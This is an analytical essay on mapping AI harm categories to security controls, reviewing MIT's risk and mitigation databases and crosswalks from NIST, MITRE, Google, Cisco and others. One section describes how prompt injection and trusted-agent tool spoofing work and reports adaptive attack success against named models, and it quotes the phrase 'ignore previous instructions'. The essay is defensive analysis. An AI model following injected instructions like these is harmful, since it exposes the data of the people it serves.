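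Knowing only that a rule or risk register "covers" subdomain 2.2 is therefore of little use to a company. The subdomain ranked high on the older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's map of governance documents. A standard on patching software libraries and a law against poisoned training data could both have added to that rank, but complying with one would do little to meet the other's requirements.

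Any heading that groups unrelated mechanisms is unhelpful for choosing controls, even one like 2.2 that names weaknesses and attacks rather than a harm. But 2.2 is easier to repair than 2.1. Splitting 2.2 into the eight rows above gives each row a much shorter list of remedies. Splitting 2.1 into leaked addresses, leaked medical records and leaked trade secrets would describe the victims' losses better, but the list of candidate controls would hardly shrink, because one faulty access rule could expose all of these.

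### What MIT's list of mitigations shows

If harms don't identify controls, we might expect people who write lists of controls to organise them some other way. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the MIT list of mitigations, provides some evidence on this. Popchanovska and colleagues later extended that list with responses from news reports.

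The 13 documents behind the list date from 2023 to 2025 and include government reports, academic papers, guidance on standards and proposed laws. The team extracted 831 mitigations from them. The team had hoped to use language models for much of this work, but the models sometimes missed mitigations, merged them or made them up, so people did the final extraction and checked every classification.

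| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Multi-factor authentication, filters on inputs and outputs |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Audits, limits on access, incident response |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Model documentation, incident reports |
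| Not classified | 16 | 2% | "Avoiding hype" |

The 12% for technical and security measures understates how much the documents offer a security team. Access management (23 mitigations), monitoring after deployment (50) and incident response (30) are under operational process, but most security engineers would consider them part of their work. Including them raises the share to about a quarter. Testing and auditing, the largest subcategory with 127 mitigations, also includes penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system.

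Saeri and colleagues tried five ways of grouping the mitigations from the first four documents:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk
- by stage of the AI system's life, from design to use
- by who carries out the mitigation or is affected by it
- by the risk that the mitigation addresses, as in the MIT risk taxonomy
- by whether it acts on the technical system or on people and organisations

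A combination of life-cycle stage and the technical/human split accommodated the most mitigations, so the team built the taxonomy on that. This fits the argument about mechanisms, since a mitigation acts on a particular part of a system at a particular time. But the evidence is weak, partly because the team doesn't report how many mitigations the grouping by risk could hold. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025), an earlier version from July, says the team wanted to group mitigations that similar people would carry out, or that belong to similar stages or processes. That aim favoured the chosen structure from the start. The July version also says the other groupings could be useful.

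The team also recorded whether each document links its mitigations to risks. Seven documents do so explicitly, two do so only by mentioning risks in their descriptions, and four don't do so at all. The gap is smaller when measured by mitigations, because those four documents are short. They contain only 71 of the 831 mitigations (9%), while the seven explicit documents contain 539 (65%).

These figures are for whole documents, however, and a document that links some of its mitigations to risks may leave others unlinked. Saeri and colleagues say that many of the mitigations don't specify a risk, and that this makes them harder to select, implement and evaluate.

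It may be possible to link a harm to a control even if a document doesn't do so. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, is one of the four documents without such links. According to the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its list of methods is meant to help manage many types of risk at once. Protecting whistleblowers, for instance, could help expose discrimination, weak security or a dangerous model, so linking it to only one harm would be misleading.

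An explicit link between a mitigation and a risk also doesn't prove that harms identify controls, because the risk may not be a harm. In Saeri and colleagues' example of an explicit link, the mitigation is a system for validating alignment, and the risk is AI pursuing its own goals. Their example of an implicit link is testing a model for dangerous capabilities. In both cases the mitigation is fairly obvious from the risk, but only because the risk is a behaviour or a capability of the system.

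The study cannot establish whether harm categories make controls harder to choose. It covers 13 hand-picked documents in English, mostly about the most capable general-purpose systems, and included no observation of people choosing controls. The study does show that someone looking for a mitigation in these documents will often have to work out what each mitigation is for.

MIT's own tools leave the same work to the user. The mitigation database links each entry to its source and its mitigation category. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe a website where users can pick a subdomain and see the relevant risks, incidents and governance documents on one page. They call this "co-location rather than synthesis", with readers drawing the connections. In April 2026, they were still exploring a systematic mapping between the risks and the mitigations.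 Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly call the repository a map rather than a tool for crossing the territory, though their complaint is that it doesn't show how to measure any of the risks, which they accept as a trade-off for being comprehensive.

Other frameworks cover the mechanisms that harm categories leave out. For example, MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* describes how to select security controls by first identifying the threats that AI adds to a system.

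### A known vulnerability without a known fix

A defender of harm lists could reply that naming the mechanism doesn't guarantee a control either. Prompt injection, the weakness in the retailer's inbox, is probably the best example.

Many security engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text separately so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. A language model receives the retailer's instructions and the stranger's email as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in boundary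 between the two, so there may never be a complete fix.

Test results support this. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from each failure and tried again over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The paper also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings. All three leaked every secret they held, Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds.

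A low success rate for a single attempt can also be misleading. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be about 99%, so some of the targets probably resisted repeated attempts. But a shop that accepts email from anyone can't assume that an attacker will send only one message.

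Newer models do very well on some standard tests of prompt injection. But *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, concludes that the problem is far from solved, because more capable models also write more complex attacks. It recommends several layers of defence rather than relying on a more resistant model.

This reply is right that knowing the mechanism isn't sufficient, since some mechanisms may have no completely effective control. But the retailer still gains a lot from knowing that prompt injection is the problem. David C advises against relying on filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can endlessly reword such phrases. He also warns against products that claim to stop the attack altogether.

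David C's more useful advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. A simple rule, taken from an online discussion, is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more access than the outsider has. Under that rule, the retailer's agent couldn't have opened the former partner's record. The retailer should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to keep language models out of that job. Knowing that the harm is a "loss of privacy" is not enough to identify any of these measures.

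### Controls close to the harm

One defence held in the April 2026 test of nine arrangements. It was an output filter, ordinary application code that checked the model's answers before they reached the user, and it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A list of harms can help the developer of such a filter work out what must not get out, and the developer doesn't need to know how an attacker will trick the model.

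In the invented example, suppose such a filter blocks any message that contains a customer's details unless the message is going to that customer. If all the data left through the agent's replies, the filter could stop the cases caused by faulty rules, hidden instructions and memorised data. Those are 80 of the 100 cases, twice as many as the best control in the table could stop. The filter would miss the thief with a stolen password, who looks like the rightful customer, and the inferred illness, which matches no stored record.

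Filtering would be harder in practice than in the test. No user should receive the test's secrets, but a retailer legitimately puts an address in every order confirmation, so the filter would have to check that each address belongs to the recipient. It would also check only the text the agent sends, so an agent tricked by a stranger could still redirect a parcel without sending any forbidden text.

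Harm lists are therefore a better guide to controls that act late in the chain, such as output filters, caps on records, backups, and prompt warnings to the people affected. These controls can work against several mechanisms at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But the figures of 80 and 85 came from checking the mechanisms row by row. A company that installed the cap only because loss of privacy topped its harm list wouldn't know that the cap could not affect 15 of the cases.

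### Harms that developers overlook

The argument about mechanisms doesn't affect another use of harm lists, which is to help people notice risks before they choose controls. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often fail to notice them.

The researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024, and only 64,116 of them (14%) had a section about risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template's placeholder text in place. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks, then merged the remaining near-duplicates by hand into a catalogue of 2,863 risks. GPT-4o's extraction agreed with human readers 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards, and its sorting of risks into MIT's domains agreed with them 84% of the time on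 a sample of 50 risks.

For their comparison, the researchers used 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and about failures and limitations of the system (37%). These are reasonable worries, since the two domains account for 27% and 24% of the incidents. The gaps are in the other domains:

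| MIT domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The gap between developers and incidents is largest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developer of the video model would probably not have found this risk in a list of vulnerabilities, because a model that produces a convincing face is working as intended and may have no flaw to list. A developer who sees "fraud" on a list of harms at least has a reason to ask how the model could contribute to it.

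The comparison has some weaknesses. The developers' percentages count repeated text, and about nine in ten mentions were repeats, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, since malicious use has the same 4% share in the catalogue without duplicates. A more serious problem is that journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a model that fails on long texts. Many people who publish on Hugging Face release general-purpose components and can't know who will use them, so some of the apparent neglect may be a reasonable division of labour. The data are also fairly old, with the incidents ending in January 2025.

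Privacy leaks and security attacks on AI systems each make up 6% of the risks researchers describe, but leaks account for 7% of incidents and attacks for only 1%. The figure for attacks may be low mostly because people outside the company seldom learn how an incident happened. A reporter can see that someone's data got out but often can't see how, so an attack that ends in a leak could easily be recorded as a leak. It would be premature, at least, for a security team to conclude from these figures that it worries too much about attacks.

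Rao and colleagues also found entries that name neither a harm nor a mechanism. One developer's card for a video model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which the researchers call too vague to help with mitigation. They recommend that every risk description include at least the situation and context in which harm might occur. For the video model, a developer could write that a scammer might use a generated video of a trusted official to get money from recent immigrants. A reader could then think of watermarking the model's videos or refusing requests to imitate real people.

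## Tables that link risks to controls

A crosswalk is a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another, such as risks to controls. Companies and research groups have published several for AI, so a security engineer rarely has to work out every link alone. Some crosswalks link a risk category directly to controls, as in "loss of privacy → encrypt stored data". Others list an attack or a failure between the two, as in "loss of privacy → stolen password → second proof of identity at login".

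A harm category alone seldom identifies a control, so tables that link harms to controls through a mechanism should be more useful. Looking up the retailer's leak in each of these tables is one way to check. The agent could open any customer's order for anyone who asked, so in a good table the retailer should find a control that restricts what the agent can open.

### Straight from risk to control

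Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman wrote *The Unified Control Framework* (2025) at Credo AI, which makes software for AI governance. The framework links 42 controls for companies that build or use AI to about 50 risk scenarios and a set of requirements drawn from laws. A company can pick the risks and laws that apply to it and find the controls that mitigate those risks or help meet those requirements.

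The team started with over 100 controls, at least one for each risk, but the same documentation, testing and monitoring kept coming up, so they merged these into 41 controls. On average, each control is linked to 4.1 scenarios, and each scenario has a little over three controls. The three scenarios for harmful content (toxic, sexually abusive, and dangerous or violent material) all have the same controls, so dividing that harm more finely changed only the details of implementation.

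One entry the team prints in full is "lack of training data transparency". According to its description, a model's behaviour is harder to explain if nobody records how developers collected and selected the training data. The team links this entry to Control 009, which is to document where the training data came from, how the system is built and how its parts interact. This link is specific enough for a developer to start writing the documentation immediately. The control also helps developers meet the EU AI Act's requirement for technical documentation. But the team also links Control 009 to "over- or under-reliance and unsafe use", where the connection is much looser because someone who trusts a chatbot too much has probably not read its documentation.

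The retailer's leak belongs under "compromised personally identifiable information". This category covers both accidents and attacks, whether the data comes from training, from records the system can open, or from inference, so it combines most of the mechanisms that an engineer would want to separate. The most obvious control in the library, Control 026, is a "privacy protection framework" that includes collecting less data and making it anonymous. Its description would not lead a reader to the lookup tool.

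Control 001, on access, comes closer. Its guidance has five steps: write a policy, assign permissions by role, set up logins, log access, and review it all regularly. But if the agent has the role of a customer-service clerk, which can open any order, the retailer could complete all five steps, file the evidence and still leak the address. The guidance mentions roles with too many permissions as a common problem, but the retailer has to notice that this applies to its agent, because Eisenberg and colleagues leave the details of each control to whoever implements it.

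To validate the framework, they mapped it to the Colorado AI Act, a 2024 state law on high-risk AI systems. They report matching 13 of 14 requirements, although they count 12 elsewhere and list 12 in their appendix. The unmatched requirement was to disclose any algorithmic discrimination that a company discovers. The team added a 42nd control, for incident response, to cover it.

This exercise shows that the library can accommodate a new law with little extra work, which is one of its main purposes, but it provides almost no evidence about security. The twelve requirements are matched to only ten of the 42 controls, and none of those ten is about access, security testing or privacy. Eight of the requirements are duties to notify someone or to publish or share information. The team judged the matches itself, and acknowledges that nobody has independently assessed whether a company that follows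 the framework would comply with the law.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1, July 2024) links 12 risks to suggested actions. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the 12, which are as mixed as MIT's subdomains because some are closer to being mechanisms than others. "Data privacy" covers leaks, unauthorised use and the unmasking of anonymous data, so a reader still has to ask how the data might get out. "Value chain and component integration" is close to being a mechanism. It covers suppliers that nobody vetted properly, so the definition almost includes the remedy.

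### Through an attack or a failure

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) separates damage inside an information system from its effects on people and society. Inside the system, it adds six properties, such as accuracy and fairness, to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Outside the system, it lists 36 negative impacts on four groups: people who use the AI, people who don't, society, and the companies that provide the AI. It links impacts to their causes and to defences.

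Inside the system, the retailer's leak is "personal information leakage", a failure of confidentiality. Kato and colleagues name two attacks that can cause it, prompt injection and membership inference, and four defences: access control, masking personal information, differential privacy and federated learning. The retailer needs access control. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one person, and federated learning trains a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Neither would help the retailer, because neither affects an order record that the agent looks up on request.

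The map also lists the same event as a privacy violation suffered by people who don't use the AI. This second entry gives six defences, including encryption, anonymisation and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. It omits access control, which the first entry includes. A reader who starts with the harm to the customer could therefore miss the most useful defence, unless they trace the harm back to the failure of confidentiality and look there.

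The link is much vaguer for physical harm. The only countermeasure listed is "defensive methods for integrity", which refers to a group of entries on problems such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. A fail-safe mechanism, which could stop a robot arm before it hits someone, is listed under the internal property of safety but not under physical harm.

The map is better at showing how harm spreads. In one chain, a prompt injection compromises a model's integrity, and the operator loses control of its output. The attacker uses the model to write disinformation, which influences people who have never used the model. Kato and colleagues have not estimated how strong any of these links is, and they have not yet covered AI agents.

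Google's *Controls*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), lists 24 controls, with the risks each one addresses and who can implement it. Eight specifically address "sensitive data disclosure", and a company that uses someone else's model can apply seven of those. One is "agent permissions", under which a company should give an agent only the tools and privileges it needs and adjust them to each request. In Google's example, which closely matches the retailer's problem, an agent that fills in a form should share only information that suits the context.

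A reader who looks up prompt injection instead will find only three specific controls: filtering inputs, filtering outputs, and training and testing the model against hostile prompts. The list leaves out agent permissions, even though limiting what a manipulated model can do is probably the best available response to prompt injection. In this table, the retailer therefore does better to look up the disclosure than the attack that caused it. Google seems to have linked permissions to the losses they limit rather than to the attacks that might exploit them.

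Some links in SAIF are less helpful. Google links the control that lets only authorised users reach specific resources to denial of service and the copying of models, but not to data disclosure, even though it seems to be the check that the lookup tool lacked. Seven of the 24 controls, including incident response and red teaming (in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses), are linked to "all" risks. An eighth, on educating users, has the entry "will vary". These entries are reasonable, since red teaming, for example, can uncover almost any problem, but they don't help anyone choose between controls.

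### From ATLAS threats to NIST controls

SAFE-AI, by Kressel and colleagues at MITRE, describes controls in more detail than any of the other tables. It links 40 threats to 100 controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. For each threat, it lists controls separately for the surrounding infrastructure, the software platform, the model and the data. It also describes the risk that remains once those controls are in place and names a related technique from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

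The retailer's leak would come under "sensitive information disclosure", which has 15 controls. Some are specific, such as least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs), rules on where information can flow, and removing sensitive data from that flow. Others are "enterprise architecture" and a "privacy program plan", which a large agency should have anyway. "Indirect prompt injection" has only six controls, including least privilege, and all are for the software platform. The team warns that these offer limited protection, because a planted instruction can come from any data source the company doesn't control.

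Kressel and colleagues put fairness outside the scope of their work but still include "AI bias" as a threat, with poisoned training data as the related attack. The six controls linked to it are generic and include configuration management, security plans, rules of behaviour for staff, and records of where data came from. None of them is a check on whether a lender's model rejects more applicants of one race. A lender whose model learned bias from accurate records of past loans would find mostly controls against tampering and poor organisation in the table. The accompanying text gives better advice, because it recommends monitoring the system's performance and the statistical properties of its data.

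SAFE-AI also shows how ATLAS fits harm into a list of attacks, by treating harm to outsiders as something an attacker does. ATLAS arranges techniques in columns that roughly follow the course of an attack, and "External Harms" is a single entry in the last column, "Impact". The same column includes denial of service and "cost harvesting", in which an attacker runs up the victim's computing bill.

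SAFE-AI links two threats to External Harms, and both concern leaks of sensitive data. Someone tracing the links back from External Harms would therefore find controls against leaks. The term "External Harms" could also cover fraud or injury, which those controls would do little to prevent.

### Detailed attacks, few controls

Cisco's framework has the opposite imbalance to SAFE-AI. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) starts with 19 goals an attacker might have, divides them into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and separately lists 25 kinds of harmful content.

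For example, the goal of impersonation includes a subtechnique called "trusted agent spoofing". An attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database query tool, but with higher priority. When the company's agents try to query the database, they connect to the attacker's tool, which can steal the data or alter the answers. An engineer who reads this can probably work out a control, such as verifying a tool's identity before any agent uses it.

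Readers often have to link risks to controls themselves. Chang and colleagues say that each goal can map to controls that prevent, detect or correct an attack, but that their first release does not cover these controls comprehensively. It does give mitigation advice for 14 threats that involve the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and for 22 that involve the supply chain.

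Giving each technique one main goal also hides some connections. The team files "detection evasion" under supply chain compromise but notes that it helps with nearly every other goal. A retailer worried about data theft could look under that goal and miss detection evasion. Even a very detailed list can lose connections this way, as with MIT's subdomains.

Chang and colleagues suggest a more practical way to link the harmful-content list to the attacks, which is to test them in combination. For instance, a tester could check whether each method of jailbreaking a model can make it produce each kind of harmful content. These tests show which attacks lead to which harms in a particular system, but not what to do about them.

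### From a risk to a test

Galdon Clavell and colleagues keep risks and mechanisms in separate fields, which fits the argument about harms and controls. They complain that many lists put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity", although the first is a mechanism through which harm arises, the second is the harm and the third is a root cause. Their taxonomy gives each risk its own list of mechanisms, and auditors attach tests to the mechanisms.

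The worked example is the leaking of personal information. The version of the taxonomy that they tested gives this risk three mechanisms:

- Disclosure: a model reveals personal data that someone entered while using it.
- Memorisation: a model repeats personal data from its training.
- Cross-customer contamination: one customer's data reaches another.

For disclosure, auditors measure the share of trials in which the data appears in the output, then convert that share to a severity from 0 to 5. The GPT-4 test with leak rates of 0%, 51% and 84% gives severities of 1, 4 and 5. The overall grade depends on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

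The severity thresholds depend on the mechanism. Memorisation reaches the top severity at a rate of 30%, but disclosure only at 60%, because people who type in their own details have some idea of the exposure, while people whose details were in the training data have none. This reasoning makes sense for a chatbot, but the retailer's customer never typed anything into the agent. The closest mechanism is probably cross-customer contamination, for which the auditors have not yet written a test. They leave this gap visible in the taxonomy, so a retailer could at least see that the mechanism was untested.

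The example ends in a grade rather than a control, but the measurement could also help with controls, because a company can run the same test before and after a change. Others are somewhat limited in how far they can build on the example, because its figures come from a published benchmark of a 2023 model and its severity thresholds are a first attempt. Eticas, the firm behind the taxonomy, also keeps most of its mechanisms and thresholds private, so outsiders can examine only a few entries in this detail.

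### Links that software can follow

Most crosswalks are tables for people to read. Golpayegani and colleagues instead write the links in a form that software can search. Their AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines the types of thing that a record can contain and how they connect, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies specific terms, including 44 sources of risk and 20 controls. The main chain runs:

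> risk source → risk → consequence → impact

A consequence is the direct result, and an impact is the effect of that result on people, society or the environment. A control can attach to any of the four. The retailer could record a limit on the agent's access as a control on the source of the risk, and a warning to the customer as a control on the impact. A table with one column for risks and one for controls would not show which of the four each control attaches to.

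How much detail a record keeps depends on who fills it in. One example in the paper is Proctify, an invented tool that watches students during online exams. The excerpt in the paper lists a risk that it will be inaccurate for people with darker skin, and a control called "bias testing". It links both to Proctify as a whole but not to each other. A person can guess that the test is for that risk, but software with only the excerpt couldn't. Bias testing would also only detect the inaccuracy, so someone would still have to fix it.

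IBM's AI Risk Atlas also uses a machine-readable format. It groups risks by origin: training data, the running model, its output, non-technical causes, and agents. IBM's open-source toolset, Risk Atlas Nexus, reuses AIRO and includes the Eticas taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider the atlas among the most practical published frameworks, but think it relies too much on automated detection and too little on human judgement. They are auditors, so they have an obvious interest in that view, though it may still be right.

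### What a link proves

Tables from three teams can address the same question differently. The table below shows whether each team's table leads the retailer to restrict what its agent can open.

| Crosswalk | Starting from leaked personal data | Starting from prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No |
| Kressel and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Kato and colleagues | Yes, from the failure inside the system; no, from the effect on people | Yes, if the injection leaks personal data; no, if it produces harmful responses |

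Linking risks to controls through a mechanism doesn't guarantee a better answer, because much depends on what the team thought a link should mean. A control might stop an attack, limit the damage, or merely be sensible to have, and most tables use the same mark for all three. A missing link is also weak evidence that a control is useless, since the team may just have put the control in another row.

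A link showing only that a control is related to a risk is weaker than one showing that the control reduces it. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control has a "non-negligible" effect on the risks it is linked to, but they don't measure the effect, and they name this as a critical limitation. A control that prevented 90% of leaks and one that prevented 2% could therefore have the same link to the same risk.

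A plausible control can do very little in practice, as a case modelled by Golpayegani and colleagues shows. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be assaulted again, and the result affects whether the victim gets protection. Because the estimate can be wrong, officers can raise it. An outside audit found that in most cases they accepted the system's score despite warning signs. A crosswalk could correctly link "inaccurate risk score" to "human override", but a police force relying on that link would have a safeguard its officers seldom used.

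#### Chains of tables

Weak links cause more trouble when someone joins several tables, for example to go from an MIT subdomain to an ATLAS technique and then to a NIST control. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the links in each of three tables hold for a particular company, and that errors in one table are independent of errors in the others. A chain through all three would hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

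Galdon Clavell and colleagues reduce this problem by labelling each link as an exact, close, broad, narrow or related match. The labels come from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies. Under its rules, software can treat the two ends of a chain of exact matches as equivalent, but not the ends of a chain of close matches, because small differences add up.

Even so, their entry for leaks of personal information leads to errors if software applies the rule. It has exact matches to MIT's privacy subdomain, to "revealing personal information in output" in IBM's atlas, and to "Prevent PII leakage", a control for personally identifiable information in the AIUC-1 standard. Software could treat MIT's subdomain and IBM's risk as the same, although MIT's also covers private facts that a model infers. It could also treat a loss of privacy as the same as a control that prevents one.

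The last of these matches looks like a mistake. Elsewhere the team avoids exact matches between a risk and a requirement to carry out an assessment, because a harm and an activity "are not the same kind of thing". They also leave a gap where they have no good match. When they compared their taxonomy with NIST's 12 generative AI risks, they reported direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four and no match for intellectual property. A company can act on a gap it knows about, but a weak match might convince it that the problem is under control.

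#### Mappings that go out of date

Crosswalks can also become outdated, because each depends on at least two documents that can change. The Eticas team ran its test on version 2 of the taxonomy. In version 3, the team renamed the entry and widened it to include confidential business information, so a company that sees old test results under the new name might think they cover trade secrets. The old identifier still redirects to the new one, and each audit records the version it used, which makes the change easier to trace.

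Laws change as well. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the EU AI Act while developing their vocabularies. Their basic concepts barely changed, but they had to update the specific terms repeatedly, so they moved those terms into a separate vocabulary. Further amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, so any crosswalk that links controls to the 2024 text now needs checking, even if its technical advice is still sound.

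A table can become incomplete when new kinds of AI system appear, even if its links are all correct. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that the main binding rules and many of the voluntary frameworks predate the spread of AI agents, and that frameworks that directly cover agents date from 2025 or later. A retailer could follow every link in an older table and still find no control for an agent with access to its order records.

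#### Testing a link

Golpayegani and colleagues examined 121 works that cite the AIRO or VAIR vocabularies and found 30 cases of reuse but only two of evaluation. Reuse by IBM and others is good evidence that people find the vocabularies convenient, but it doesn't show that using them leads to better choices of controls.

Experiments on individual defences can test some of the links. In the April 2026 test of nine defences against prompt injection, only the output filter, which worked outside the model, held. Google links prompt injection to both output filtering and adversarial training. Adversarial training relies on the model, so the test suggests that the link to output filtering deserves much more weight, at least for secrets that should never reach any user. The experiment did not test whether companies choose better defences when they have a crosswalk.

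Eisenberg and colleagues propose measuring the effect of controls by linking risks to public incident databases and companies' own incident records. The public databases would be hard to use for this because news reports rarely describe which controls a company had in place before an incident. Companies know which controls they had, but each may have too few serious incidents to compare.

A company can test the links between risks and controls that it relies on. For example, a retailer could send its AI agent 100 messages that ask for other customers' addresses, restrict the agent's lookup tool, and send them again. If the agent gave out 60 addresses the first time and none the second, the retailer would have good evidence that the control works against those messages, but it would still need testers to try new ones.

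## Choosing controls by starting from the loss

A retailer that restricts its agent's lookup tool has decided that preventing address leaks is worth the money and that the lookup tool is the place to spend it. Grading how bad the loss would be can help the retailer decide how much protection to buy. The grade doesn't show where a control should go, so to choose one, the retailer has to start from the loss and work backwards through the system until it finds a step that a control could block.

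### Rating the loss

US federal agencies have graded harm for security purposes since NIST published *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) in 2004. For each type of information it holds, an agency separately rates how bad it would be to lose confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Level | Effect on operations, assets or people | Harm to individuals |
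|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but with no death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Death or serious life-threatening injury |

The result is a security category with three entries:

> SC(information type) = {(confidentiality, level), (integrity, level), (availability, level)}

A police force might rate its most sensitive investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest level among them for each property, which NIST calls the "high water mark". In one NIST example, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and routine office records. A loss of integrity or availability would be severe for the sensor data, while any loss would be minor for the office records, so the system rates high for integrity and availability.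 Confidentiality comes out low, but the managers raise it to moderate because an outsider could learn how the system itself works.

FIPS 199 doesn't bind a retailer, though private companies can use it. If the retailer thinks only about complaints and a fine, it might rate the confidentiality of its order records as moderate. If it thinks about a customer hiding from a violent former partner, the right level is high, because the customer could be killed. The definitions cover harm to individuals, so any business that stores home addresses should probably consider the second case. Suppose it also rates integrity as moderate, since someone could redirect parcels, and availability as low:

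> SC(order records) = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

A list of harms is useful here. Someone who has never seen stalking on such a list could easily choose a lower level.

### From a rating to a baseline

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue into low, moderate and high baselines. The high water mark applies again, this time across the three properties, so a single "high" rating makes the whole system high-impact. The retailer would therefore start from the high baseline.

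NIST's reason for this is that a compromise of one property usually affects the others. But under this approach, a worry about leaked addresses also brings in strict contingency planning for a system that could be offline for a day without much damage. Agencies can correct this by tailoring the baseline. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability, compared with ten that support only confidentiality and seven that support only integrity. The retailer could consider downgrading the 39, as long as a risk assessment supports the change and the retailer records its reasons.

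Tailoring can also add controls. The baselines don't assume an organisation has malicious insiders or faces advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). If a clerk might look up a former partner's address, the retailer probably needs controls beyond the baseline.

The rating is therefore reasonable for setting a minimum level of protection, but it doesn't account for how likely a leak is or how it would happen. The order records would get the same rating whether the main danger was the AI agent, a stolen laptop or a careless courier. The ratings also cover only harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so they leave out discriminatory refunds.

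NIST plans to do some of the tailoring for AI systems. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The single-agent overlay would suit the retailer.

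NIST's SP 800-53 control overlays for AI don't seem close to completion. As of 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), offered only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay from January 2026. The latest change was to the project's name, from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, a company that wants SP 800-53 controls matched to AI threats can use MITRE's SAFE-AI.

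### Severe harm as a trigger for security

Developers of the most capable models also base the level of security on the severity of harm, but they look at what a model could help someone do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all broadly require the developer to test whether a model has a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer must strengthen protections, which can include making the model's weights harder to steal.

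Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, express the idea behind such thresholds as a hazard: safeguards that do not match a model's actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding rule is that safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. From public documents and some assumptions of their own, they put together the protections that a typical developer might have for its weights:

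- limits on how much data can leave the network
- approval by several people before anyone gets access
- hardware security keys
- separate network segments
- central monitoring

This list comes from thinking about how a thief would copy a very large file, and nobody could derive it from the words "biological weapon". The limit on outgoing data, for example, slows down the theft however the thief got in. The threshold determines when a developer needs such measures, but choosing them takes a separate analysis of theft.

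A threshold also needs someone to act on it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can restrict it. They don't conclude that no such person exists, since developers may not have published the role. But an outsider can't check whether crossing a threshold would have any effect.

### Two attempts to grade harm

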